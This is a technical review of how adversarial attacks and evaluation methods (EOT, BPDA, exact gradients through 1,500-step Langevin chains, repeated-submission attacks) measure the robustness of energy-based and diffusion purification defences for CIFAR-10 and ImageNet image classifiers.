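The two rules can also disagree however many chains the defender runs. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 logit in 55% of the chains and the wrong class leads by 2 in the other 45%. The correct class wins the vote, but the average margin is −0.35, so F predicts the wrong class. Hill and colleagues mention the alternative of averaging probabilities instead of logits, which would limit the influence of a few very confident chains.

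### Why one wrong answer is not a break

An attack with 50 steps gives the defence at least 50 chances to make a mistake. Suppose a single chain labels an image correctly 95% of the time and the attacker's changes have no effect. The chance of at least one wrong label in 50 runs is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An evaluator who stops at the first wrong label would very likely record this image as broken, although a majority vote of 15 chains would mislabel it less than once in a million tries.

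Earlier evaluations of random defences used either a single run or the same number of runs as for the attack gradient, typically 10 to 30. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied between runs with H ≈ 10 chains but was consistently correct with H ≈ 150. They therefore use 15 chains at each attack step to compute the gradient and a provisional label, and run 150 chains only if that label is wrong. The image counts as broken if the average prediction of the 150 chains is also wrong. Otherwise the attack continues. Using 150 chains at every step would take ten times as much computation.

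The attack needs fewer chains than the defence. Its strength levelled off at 20 to 30, while the defence would still have gained slightly from more than 150. A borderline image can also fail by chance, because an attack with five restarts of 50 steps each can put it through the 150-chain test many times, and a single failure counts as a successful attack. When Hill and colleagues ran attacks for several hundred steps, a few succeeded only late in the run, and they thought randomness left after averaging probably caused some of these.

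### What 50 chains change

In 2026, Du and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on their version of the model, which has a smooth activation function. Natural accuracy was 75.9% with one chain and 84.5% with 50. In another of their experiments, it was 72.2% with one chain and 85.7% with 50. The one-chain accuracy differed by almost four points between the experiments, and the 50-chain accuracy by about one.

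The 8.6-point gain implies that the chains disagree about a large share of unattacked photographs. If the average is right only when at least half the chains are right, averaging can raise the expected accuracy on any one image by at most 50 percentage points. At least about 17% of the 510 test images must then get the right label from some chains and a wrong label from others.

Averaging makes the final prediction more likely to match the one most chains give. With the approximate attack gradient (BPDA), robust accuracy rose from 44.1% with one chain to 49.8% with 50. With exact gradients it fell from 8.4% to 6.1%, because most chains misclassified the attacked images and averaging removed the occasional correct prediction. Averaging therefore makes the measurement more reliable, but it cannot correct the prediction for an attacked image that F misclassifies.

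### Testing again after the attack

Hill and colleagues run their check inside the attack. Du and colleagues separate the two in their framework, which they call MEFA:

1. Run the whole attack once and save the attacked image.
2. Purify the saved image with H fresh chains, average the logits, and record whether the label is right.
3. Repeat step 2 with other values of H as needed, without repeating the attack.

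For the energy-based defence, the second step took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. Du and colleagues chose 50 chains on CIFAR-10 to balance stability against computation.

The choice of image to save also matters. In one plotted example, the loss was much lower at the first wrong label than later in the attack, and it settled after about 20 steps. The first wrong label is partly due to chance, because the evaluator picks a moment when a random run went badly. Instead of saving the image from that moment, Du and colleagues save the final image, or the one with the highest loss when the attack adapts its step size. This rule could occasionally miss an earlier image that really fooled F, but the risk is small once the loss has settled.

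The same 60 images were attacked three times to see how much a single chain distorts the result. The defence was DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise to an image and then removes it in many small random steps with a diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one chain per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50 chains.

*DiffAttack* (2023) had reported that its attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.9%, from the 70.6% measured with an earlier attack. Du and colleagues also re-tested this result by running the published attack, saving its images and purifying them again. Robust accuracy was 55.5% with one fresh chain and 61.6% with 50. On a second type of diffusion defence, robust accuracy rose from a reported 54.7% to 67.7%.

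Different test images could explain a few points of these differences, but hardly 15. More of the rise came from switching to fresh noise than from averaging, as expected if the original attack had counted some unlucky runs as successes. Du and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, so they stood to benefit from this result. Their own attack left 42.8% accuracy on the same 50-chain test, so re-testing did not raise every figure.

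### Attackers who can try again

F describes a system that averages a very large number of chains. A company that wants quick answers might run only one chain, and an attacker might then be able to submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabels it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says the proper treatment of randomness in these evaluations is still debated.

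*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues against random defences. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p < 1, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N, so an attacker can resubmit the same image until it is misclassified. The paper calls this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Repetition doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, which gives the same answer every time. The attacker needs only the returned label, not gradients or knowledge of the model.

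Averaging reduces this danger without removing it. The table gives the chance that an image survives ten independent submissions, using majority votes and a single rival class:

| Chance that one chain is right | One chain per prediction | Majority of 15 | Majority of 151 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 32% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 9% | 94% |
| 75% | 6% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

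With 151 chains, only images very close to a class boundary remain vulnerable. Lucas and colleagues saw the same pattern with randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into simulated predictions. Even with 100 copies per vote, repeated attempts pushed accuracy below that of a fixed-noise version.

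In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran DiffPure ten times on each of 512 CIFAR-10 images. On unattacked images, the average run was right 91.0% of the time, but only 76.6% of the images were classified correctly in all ten runs. Under their attack at 8/255, the figures were 42.5% and 22.7%. Someone with ten tries at each image would thus have seen at least one error on nearly half of the images that an average run gets right, or about a sixth with no attack.

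They also prove that an unbiased estimate of an image's chance of surviving M submissions requires at least M test runs. If each run is correct with probability p, that chance is p^M. The expected value of any estimate computed from N right-or-wrong results is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, so it cannot equal p^M for every p when N is smaller than M. A single run estimates p, which is 90% for an image with a 35% chance of surviving ten submissions.

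### Votes and fixed noise

The usual reply is that a defender should deploy the averaged classifier as well as test it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, accept that DiffPure fails when it relies on one purified copy and propose a majority vote instead. They attacked 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with exact gradients and compared the vote with the worst of N runs, a measure that counts an image as broken if any run gets it wrong:

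| Purified copies | Natural accuracy of the vote | Robust accuracy of the vote | Robust accuracy, worst run | Purification time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 5.3 s |
| 10 | 91.0% | 39.5% | 17.2% | 6.5 s |
| 128 | 92.2% | 47.7% | 17.6% | 26.5 s |

The attack on the 128-copy system also averaged its gradient over 128 copies instead of 10, so the attacker had better gradients but still did worse against the vote. Kassis, in slides on *DiffBreak*, argues that testing one random run overstates robustness and taking the worst of N runs understates it. The worst run is a fair measure for a service that uses one chain and accepts retries, but it is too harsh for a service that votes over all N chains.

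The times in the table also weaken the objection that deployed systems can run only a few chains. Purifying ten copies on one graphics card took about a quarter longer than purifying one, because the card processed them together. A login system can limit the remaining risk by blocking a user after ten failures. But Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so attackers can retry without limit.

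Voting doesn't help if the attack makes most of the chains give the wrong class. When Kassis and colleagues replaced pixel-by-pixel changes with smooth ones that spread over neighbouring pixels, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3% even with 128 votes. The attacked images had to look similar to the originals but did not have to stay within 8/255 of them, so this result is not directly comparable with the others.

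Lucas and colleagues prefer to remove the randomness by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so the same image always gets the same noise. They tried this on JEM, an earlier energy-based defence using one network as both classifier and energy function. Robustness was nearly identical with fixed and fresh noise, whether they used one, two or five chains. With DiffPure, fixing the noise lowered robust accuracy from 88% to 67%, though alternating between three fixed noise patterns restored it. They conclude that the robustness comes mostly from the cleaning rather than the randomness.

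The DiffPure result only weakly supports that conclusion. Attacks using exact gradients later cut the defence's robust accuracy to below 50%, so the original attack probably missed most of the failures. Fixing the noise is still useful for checking an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators to confirm that the attack succeeds against fixed noise, then bring the randomness back gradually. An attack that fails even against fixed noise is probably not working correctly.

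Fixing the noise in Langevin purification stops an attacker from gaining anything by resubmitting the same file, but the attacker could change one pixel slightly before each attempt. If the chain magnifies small differences, as Hill and colleagues argue, each near-copy would produce a different result, almost as if the noise were redrawn each time. Averaging many chains also protects against these retries, except on borderline images.

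The published accuracies for the Langevin defence come from one chain or from an average of 50 or 150 chains, and they don't measure how well the defence withstands repeated submissions. In Du and colleagues' tests, one chain misclassified about a quarter of the unattacked photographs, so a service that used one chain and allowed unlimited retries would be easy to fool without computing any attack.

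## The reported robustness and the approximate-gradient attack behind it

Averaging over many chains gives the attacker a fixed target, but the attacker still has to work out how to change each pixel. Hill and colleagues used an approximate gradient rather than computing the exact one through their 1,500 Langevin steps. The same approximation had already broken several other purifiers, but under this attack the defended classifier still got 54.9% of CIFAR-10 images right. At the time this looked like strong evidence of robustness, because they knew of no stronger attack on defences of this kind.

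### Two obstacles for the attacker

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the submitted image x. The classifier receives only the purified image x̂, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_x̂ L, where J = (I − (τ²/2)H_K) ⋯ (I − (τ²/2)H₁)

The factor ∇_x̂ L is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the purified image, computed with one backward pass. The matrix J describes how a tiny change to the submitted image changes the purified one. It is a product of one factor per Langevin step, and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at step k.

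Both factors depend on the noise, so two runs on the same image give two different gradients. Averaging over chains (EOT) solves this, because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. If the mean of a pixel's gradient across chains is a quarter of its standard deviation, one chain gives the right sign 60% of the time, 15 chains 83% and 150 chains 99.9%. Restarting the attack many times with one noisy gradient per step is a poor substitute for averaging. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-evaluates thirteen published defences, recommends stabilising the gradient at every step instead of running many attacks that fail.

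The length of the chain also makes memory a problem. Software that computes gradients normally stores the intermediate results of every step until it has worked backwards through them. Each Langevin step includes a forward and a backward pass through the energy network, and 15 chains of 1,500 steps have 22,500 steps in total. Even if the attacker can compute the product J, it may be useless. A component that shrinks by 1% at every step falls to about three ten-millionths of its original size after 1,500 steps, and one that grows by 1% at every step becomes about three million times larger.

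Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA to get round this. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass but replaces it on the backward pass with a simple function g that approximates it. A purifier is supposed to return nearly the same image, so the usual choice is the identity, g(x) = x. Its derivative is the identity matrix, so J drops out of the formula.

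Athalye and colleagues found that the real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. Against one defence, an attack that replaced it with an approximation in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective. They also warned that BPDA often needs more attack steps than exact gradients would, because its gradients are slightly wrong at each step.

Combining BPDA and EOT gives the gradient that Hill and colleagues used:

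Δ(x, y) = (1/H) Σ_h ∇_{x̂_h} L( (1/H) Σ_h f(x̂_h), y )

The attacker purifies the image H times, averages the logits of the copies x̂₁, …, x̂_H, and computes the loss for the correct label y. The attacker then computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each purified copy, averages the gradients, and uses the result to change the submitted image in the direction that raises the loss. This treats the Langevin chain as the identity function, so the attacker doesn't have to keep any of the chain's intermediate results in memory.

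### How earlier purifiers fell

Athalye and colleagues tried their techniques on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence gave attackers no useful gradient to follow. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

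PixelDefend has a similar aim to Langevin purification. It uses a generative model to search for a more probable image within a small distance of the submitted one. Its developers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 with an ordinarily trained classifier. They dismissed attacks that compute gradients through the whole procedure, because the gradients would vanish and the computation would take too long. BPDA avoided both problems by treating purification as the identity function in the backward pass, and cut the accuracy to 9%.

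Another of the seven defenses resized and padded each ImageNet image at random. Its developers had called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to average over the patterns and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

ME-Net shows why an attacker needs both techniques. It deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image by matrix estimation, and classifies the result with a network trained on such reconstructions. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports 35% accuracy under BPDA alone, which agrees with the developers' own test, and 15% when the attack also averages over 40 random masks. The attack worked even though approximating the purifier by the identity was inaccurate, since the reconstructed images were not close to the originals. Some of the remaining 15% came from the classifier itself, which stayed above 10%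 accuracy even when attacked without the preprocessing.

One of the broken purifiers, MALADE, used Langevin dynamics. *Robustifying models against adversarial attacks by Langevin dynamics* introduced it, and it follows gradients estimated by a denoising network trained with class labels. On handwritten digits, MALADE kept 82.5% accuracy under BPDA and EOT with perturbations limited to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its developers measured 0.48% accuracy under ordinary 100-step PGD, without BPDA or EOT.

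### The attack on the Langevin defence

By 2020, then, a new purifier had to withstand BPDA and EOT before anyone would take it seriously. Hill and colleagues made the combination their main attack. For each test image the procedure is:

1. Purify the clean image with 150 chains and average the logits. If the label is already wrong, count the image as lost.
2. Start the attack from a random point within 8/255 of the clean image.
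3. Run 15 chains from the current image. Use them to get a provisional label and the gradient Δ.
4. If the provisional label is wrong, run 150 new chains. If their average is also wrong, the attack has succeeded.
5. Otherwise, move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction given by the sign of Δ, bring it back within the limit if necessary, and return to step 3. Do this up to 50 times.
6. Repeat from a new random point, for five attempts in all. One success is enough to count the image as broken.

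One evaluation of the 10,000 test images took about 2.5 days on four consumer graphics cards. At 13 seconds per 100 chains, one attempt of 50 steps should take roughly that long, so five attempts would take considerably longer.

The results looked good compared with those of other defences at 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that trades some accuracy on clean images for robustness, and the semi-supervised version adds unlabelled training images.

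| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Classifier's training images | Attack | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin purification | Ordinary | BPDA + EOT | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | Attacked | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | Attacked | PGD | 84.9% | 56.4% |
| Semi-supervised adversarial training | Attacked | PGD | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| PixelDefend | Ordinary | BPDA | 95% | 9% |
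| ME-Net | Reconstructed | BPDA + EOT | 94% | 15% |
| MALADE | Ordinary | PGD | not given | 0.5% |

Hill and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2021 as the first purifier able to secure an ordinarily trained classifier, calling this a "long-standing open problem that this work resolves". The claim was reasonable given the figures in the table, where every earlier purifier had failed when the classifier had no special training, and this one outperformed standard adversarial training by nine points.

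The attack with BPDA and EOT lowered accuracy to 24 points below the 78.9% left by the attack on the classifier alone. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats it as a warning sign when an attack designed for a defence does hardly better than one that ignores it, which was not the case here.

But the table compares measurements made in different ways. An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network, so PGD can follow its exact gradient. For the Langevin defence, PGD followed the approximate gradient Δ, which leaves out the whole chain. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack may exist, and there was much more room for one against the purifier than against the adversarially trained networks.

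### Other datasets and larger perturbations

With the same settings, the defence had 67.6% robust accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and 92.2% accuracy without an attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy without an attack was 51.7%, so robust accuracy could not be higher than that. Hill and colleagues nevertheless described the defence as competitive with adversarial training on both datasets.

They also varied how much the attack could change each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the defence was more robust than standard adversarial training for a range of medium-sized changes, but less robust than semi-supervised adversarial training. Under the ℓ2 limit, it was more robust than both, with a large lead over standard adversarial training for medium and large changes.

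Their explanation is that the two adversarially trained networks had learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks specifically, whereas the energy-based model had never trained on attacks. This is probably right about the adversarially trained networks. Networks trained against one kind of change are known to resist other kinds less well, and Athalye and colleagues had already noted this about Mądry's method. It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from the purifier, because the ℓ2 attack on it used the same approximate gradient.

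### The 2022 models and ImageNet

Two years later, Hill and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the model they had trained with rejuvenated chains. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the model had 79% natural and 56.7% robust accuracy. The 1.8-point gain in robust accuracy over the earlier defence is only about twice the sampling error. The gain looks larger among the images that each defence classified correctly before any attack. The earlier defence still classified 65% of these correctly under attack, and the later one 72%.

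On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a purifier trained without labels protected a pretrained EfficientNet-B7 classifier. The defence had 68.4% natural accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy at 2/255. This roughly matched Fast and Free, two forms of adversarial training that need relatively little computation. They had 60.9% and 64.4% natural accuracy, and both had 43.4% robust accuracy.

Hill and colleagues then repeated the ImageNet test with a heavier attack, using 32 chains for each gradient and 200 attack steps instead of 50. Robust accuracy on 1,600 images was 38%, which they considered consistent with the main result. But the drop of 3.8 points is about three times the sampling error, so the standard attack had probably not quite reached its full strength. Part of the drop may be due to chance misclassification of borderline images, which a longer attack tests more often.

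### Why a saturated attack was not enough

When Hill and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 steps, most of the images that ended up misclassified were misclassified within the first 50. Using more than 20 to 30 chains per gradient also strengthened the attack very little. They concluded that accuracy under BPDA with EOT would have stayed close to 54.9% even with unlimited computation.

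That conclusion has held up. Du and colleagues attacked the original network again in 2026 with the same type of gradient and measured 53.5% on their 510 images, which differs from the earlier result by an amount well within sampling error.

The diagnostics tested whether the attack had enough steps and chains to make full use of Δ, but could not test whether Δ pointed in a good direction. More chains bring the estimate closer to the average BPDA gradient, which still replaces J with the identity. More steps follow the same approximate gradient for longer.

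Suppose a classifier is ten times as sensitive to changes along a narrow direction, where natural images vary by 0.1, as along a broad one, where they vary by 0.5. With τ = 0.01, a chain of 1,500 steps leaves under 0.1% of a change along the narrow direction and 74% of a change along the broad one. BPDA does not account for this difference, so under an ℓ2 limit the attacker puts almost all of the change into the narrow direction, where the chain erases it. With the correct J, nearly all of the change would go into the broad direction and the loss would rise about nine times as much, a gap that averaging over even a million chains would not close.

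The original network made the problem harder to detect. Its energy is piecewise linear, so J is exactly the identity for almost every image. Du and colleagues point out that PGD with exact gradients is then equivalent to BPDA, so differentiating through the whole chain would have returned the same Δ even with unlimited memory. Yet the chain clearly does erase changes as large as an attacker's, because they move the image from one linear piece of the energy to another. The exact derivative describes only changes too small to do this, which are no use to an attacker.

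*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already shown a way past this kind of obstacle. It describes a network with a discontinuous activation function, whose loss stays nearly flat over tiny regions and jumps between them. Exact gradients were valid only inside one flat region, so PGD found adversarial images more or less by chance. An attack that averaged the gradient over as many as 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step reduced accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The perturbations had a standard deviation of 8/255, so the averaged gradient reflected the loss over the distance an attacker can move the image. In their diagnostics, Hill and colleagues varied the attack limit, the number of attack steps and the number of chains, but not how the gradient passed through the purifier.

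Hill and colleagues had considered exact gradients and had a reason to doubt them. The original evaluations of JEM and IGEBM, two earlier energy-based defences, used attacks that differentiated through their much shorter chains. Hill and colleagues found that an attack on the classifier alone was as strong as those attacks or much stronger, and suggested that the complicated second derivatives might obfuscate the gradient. That is a good reason to distrust one particular exact-gradient attack, but it also means that the robustness measured with it was too high. The finding doesn't show how a smoother energy function would fare.

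Hill and colleagues' suggestion that chaos in the chain misleads the attacker should have raised the same worry. If that is the main reason for the 54.9%, the adversarial images still exist and the attack failed to find them, which is the situation Athalye and colleagues had warned about. Athalye and colleagues also insisted that a defence does not become more robust because an attack takes longer to run, and Hill and colleagues agreed.

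The usual checklist would not have settled the matter either. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks miss.
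- Raising the limit on the size of the change does not make the attack more successful.

They added that these signs may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had started treating the list as a sufficient test, and argued that it cannot be conclusive. All five signs detect attacks that perform worse than they obviously should. An approximate gradient that works fairly well, as BPDA did here, can show none of the signs even if a much better gradient remains untried.

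## Attacks that differentiate through the whole chain

Hill and colleagues reported 54.9% accuracy in 2020 against an attack that used an approximate gradient, which left out the purification chain. In May 2026, Du and colleagues attacked a close copy of the defence with the exact gradient through all 1,500 Langevin steps. The copy's accuracy was 49.8% under the approximate gradient and 6.1% under the exact one. Mitch Hill, who led the 2020 work, is a co-author of the attack. The copy's energy network has a smooth activation function, unlike the original's, so it is harder to say what the result means for the original.

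### One factor for each Langevin step

Each Langevin step multiplies a small change to the image by I − (τ²/2)H_k, where H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at step k. The noise does not depend on the image, so it does not affect this factor. The exact gradient therefore requires the product of 1,500 such factors, one per step.

For a CIFAR-10 image, each H_k has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. The attacker never has to write one out, because the attack needs only its effect on a single vector. Let v_K be the classifier's gradient at the purified image. Working backwards from there, the attacker repeats

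v_{k−1} = v_k − (τ²/2)H_k v_k

The product H_k v_k is the gradient of the scalar v_k · ∇U(x) with v_k held fixed, so one more backward pass through the calculation of ∇U computes it. After 1,500 of these updates, v_0 is the gradient of the loss with respect to the submitted image.

By default, deep-learning software treats a computed gradient as a constant and does not keep the record needed to differentiate it again. Unless the attacker changes this setting, every H_k drops out, every factor becomes the identity, and the attack becomes BPDA without an error message. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier attacks on guided diffusion purifiers had omitted such second-order terms.

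An attacker can use the factors to work out which changes the chain will erase and which it will magnify. On a ridge between two regions of low energy, the energy curves downwards, so the factor is greater than 1. If it is 1.005, a change grows 2.7 times larger over 200 steps near the ridge. An attacker with the exact gradient can push a photograph towards such a ridge and let the chain carry it into another class.

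Kassis and colleagues argue that exact-gradient attacks on diffusion purifiers work by steering the purifier into generating images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes the attacker as implicitly optimising the purifier's weights. The weights never change, so it is best read as a claim about what a fixed network can produce from a well-chosen input.

### Recomputing the steps instead of storing them

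Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's output at every step. When Du and colleagues measured its memory use for one CIFAR-10 image, it grew in proportion to the number of steps, and a 16 GB graphics card ran out of memory beyond about 150 steps.

They avoided the problem with gradient checkpointing, a technique from 2016 for training very deep networks:

1. Run the whole chain forwards. Save only the image and the noise at each step, and move them off the graphics card.
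2. Classify the purified image and compute v_K.
3. Load the image from just before the last step and recompute that one step, this time keeping the layer outputs.
4. Use them to compute v_{K−1}, then delete them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier step, back to the submitted image.

The card holds the layer outputs of only one step at a time, so they take the same amount of memory for 10 steps as for 1,500. The saved images take about 12 kilobytes each, or 18 megabytes for 1,500 of them. Every step runs twice, and the attack takes about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation would on a card with enough memory for it. Where memory allowed a comparison, the two methods gave the same gradient to within about one part in a million.

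Checkpointing was available when Hill and colleagues built their defence, but hardly anyone used it on purifiers at the time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which introduced DiffPure, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) explained that earlier groups had run out of memory and fallen back on approximate gradients or gradient-free attacks. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards in time. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

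Kassis and colleagues found that a standard solver library for diffusion models rounds its time steps, so a careless implementation of checkpointing recomputes each step at a slightly different time from the original. A Langevin chain has no time variable, so it avoids this error.

The attack is still slow. With 100 attack steps, 20 chains per gradient and 1,500 steps per chain, attacking one image takes 3 million Langevin steps in the forward pass alone. An experiment on the energy-based defence took 4.5 days for 510 images.

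### Accuracy under the exact gradient

Du and colleagues trained an energy-based model with the same architecture as the original but replaced its leaky ReLU activation with a smooth version. They attacked it with fixed steps of 2/255, then purified each final image again with 50 fresh chains to get a stable label. For comparison, they attacked two diffusion purifiers in the same way: DiffPure, which uses a continuous-time diffusion model, and a discrete-time version (DDPM).

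| Defence | Attack limit | Accuracy without attack | BPDA with EOT | Exact gradient with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin, smooth network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| Langevin, smooth network | ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.5% | 73.1% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure | ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.6% | 89.8% | 77.6% |
| DDPM | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| DDPM | ℓ2, 0.5 | 89.8% | 85.1% | 68.2% |

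The 6.1% accuracy is 31 correctly classified images out of 510, with a standard error of about one percentage point. A second attack, which adapts its step size, also reduced accuracy to 6.1%. Since an undefended classifier scores 0%, the smooth purifier gives almost no protection at 8/255.

The purification defense does better under the ℓ2 limit, but classifiers of the same design trained against ℓ2 attacks keep about 79% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023).

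Under the ℓ∞ limit, replacing BPDA with the exact gradient lowered the scores of all three purifiers by similar amounts, 44 points for the Langevin chain and DiffPure and 41 for DDPM. The Langevin chain ended up much lower because BPDA was already more effective against it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that BPDA does so little to diffusion purifiers because they make large, structured changes even to clean images, which badly violates the assumption that purification returns nearly the same image. BPDA works well on blurring and JPEG compression, which change images only slightly. A Langevin chain may lie somewhere in between, though nobody has measured this.

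It is also unclear why diffusion purifiers are more robust than energy-based ones to attacks that use the exact gradient. Their smaller loss of natural accuracy and the very small size of the energy network both suggest that diffusion purifiers model natural images better. But the purifiers also differ in how much noise they add and when, and no experiment separates these factors.

DiffPure's accuracy under attack falls as the attack's gradient gets closer to the exact one. Du and colleagues measured 86.1% accuracy under BPDA, while Nie and colleagues had reported 70.6% with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim's surrogate method, which differentiates through a shortened version of the denoising process, reduced accuracy to 50.6% when Du and colleagues re-ran it, and the exact gradient reduced it to 41.8%.

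### Tests by other groups

Two independent groups had already tested the score-based purifier of Yoon, Hwang and Lee, which is similar to the Langevin defence but takes far fewer steps. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the image, takes ten noise-free steps along a learned gradient, and averages the classifier's predictions over ten copies. Ordinary backpropagation through so few steps fits in memory, but Yoon, Hwang and Lee had used BPDA with EOT as their strongest attack and reported 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

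Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, pointed out that BPDA was unnecessary here. They computed the gradient directly, averaged it over 200 random copies, and measured 33.7% accuracy on 1,000 images. Lee and Kim ran both attacks and found 66.9% with BPDA and 33.5% with the direct gradient. They did the same for three other purifiers, and in every case BPDA overstated the accuracy by 33 to 52 points.

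By 2022 there was good reason to doubt the 54.9%. Croce and colleagues had warned that BPDA with the identity "can be weaker for procedures consisting of many iterations", and the Langevin chain runs for 1,500 steps. They listed Hill and colleagues' defence in an appendix but did not test it. Crum and colleagues trained their own Langevin purifiers in 2023, and their strongest attack was again BPDA with EOT.

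The exact-gradient attack on a long chain first appeared in Yuan Du's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Evaluation Framework On Adversarial Purification* (2025), and Du's paper with Hill and HanQin Cai followed. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the Langevin result or published a reply.

The attack code that produced the 6.1% is probably sound, though. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also used checkpointing to compute the full gradient of DiffPure, and measured 42.2% robust accuracy with 100 noising steps. That is within half a point of Du and colleagues' figure, although the two groups used different code.

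### The original network has no second derivative to use

Du and colleagues compare their 6.1% with the 54.9% from 2020, but those figures are for different networks. The 6.1% is for the smooth network, so the fair comparison is with that network's 49.8%.

The original leaky ReLU energy is piecewise linear, so every factor I − (τ²/2)H_k is the identity and an exact-gradient attack on it would be the same as BPDA. Purification restored the correct label to most images that were attacked without accounting for the chain, even though identity factors, taken literally, imply that the chain preserves every small change to the image.

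A one-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Along a direction in which natural images have a spread of 0.1, the ideal energy is a parabola. If the leaky ReLU network approximates it with straight pieces 0.02 wide, the slope changes by 2 at each joint, so a Langevin step with τ = 0.01 moves an image 0.0001 farther on one side of a joint than on the other.

Two chains start 0.03 apart, about the most an ℓ∞ attacker can change one pixel value, and run with the same noise. At first, at least one joint always lies between them, and the upper chain is on the steeper piece. The gap shrinks by about 0.5% per step on average, the same rate as on the parabola, and is almost gone after 1,500 steps.

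If the starting points are only 10⁻⁹ apart, a joint falls between them in about one run in 13,000. In all the others, the gap is still 10⁻⁹ after 1,500 steps. When a joint does separate the chains, the upper one overshoots the lower one by about 0.0001, a hundred thousand times the original gap. Averaged over all runs, these rare jumps close the gap as quickly as the parabola does.

Backpropagation computes the limit as the gap between the original and perturbed images shrinks to zero. In that limit, the chance that a joint between linear pieces of the energy function falls between them is also zero. The computed gradient is therefore the same for every chain and corresponds to the change surviving in full.

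This also undermines the justification for EOT, because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients only if each chain's result varies smoothly with the starting image. On the leaky ReLU network, each result jumps whenever a joint falls between two neighbouring starting points. The defended classifier F still changes gradually with the image, because averaging over the noise smooths out nearly all of these jumps. But part of F's slope comes from the jumps, and the average of the chains' gradients leaves that part out.

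Rounding the joints repairs the gradient, and the rounding can be slight. Suppose that each joint in the example becomes a bend 0.002 wide. A chain is on a bend in about one step out of ten, and the curvature there is strong enough to shrink a tiny gap by 5%. About 150 such steps leave 0.05% of the gap, the same as on the parabola. The smooth activation that Du and colleagues used is of this kind:

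0.51x + 0.49√(x² + 0.0001) − 0.0049

The activation function's slope rises from 0.02 to 1, mostly within a few hundredths of zero. Its second derivative is 49 at zero and only about 0.05 at a distance of 0.1. The function looks almost identical to a leaky ReLU, but the network has thousands of units, and at every step of the chain some of them have inputs close enough to zero for the second derivative to be large.

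### Masked gradients or real robustness

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, stochastic gradients depend on the defence's random numbers, and exploding or vanishing gradients come from very deep computations. A Langevin chain through a leaky ReLU network has shattered gradients, even though the software returns a gradient without an error.

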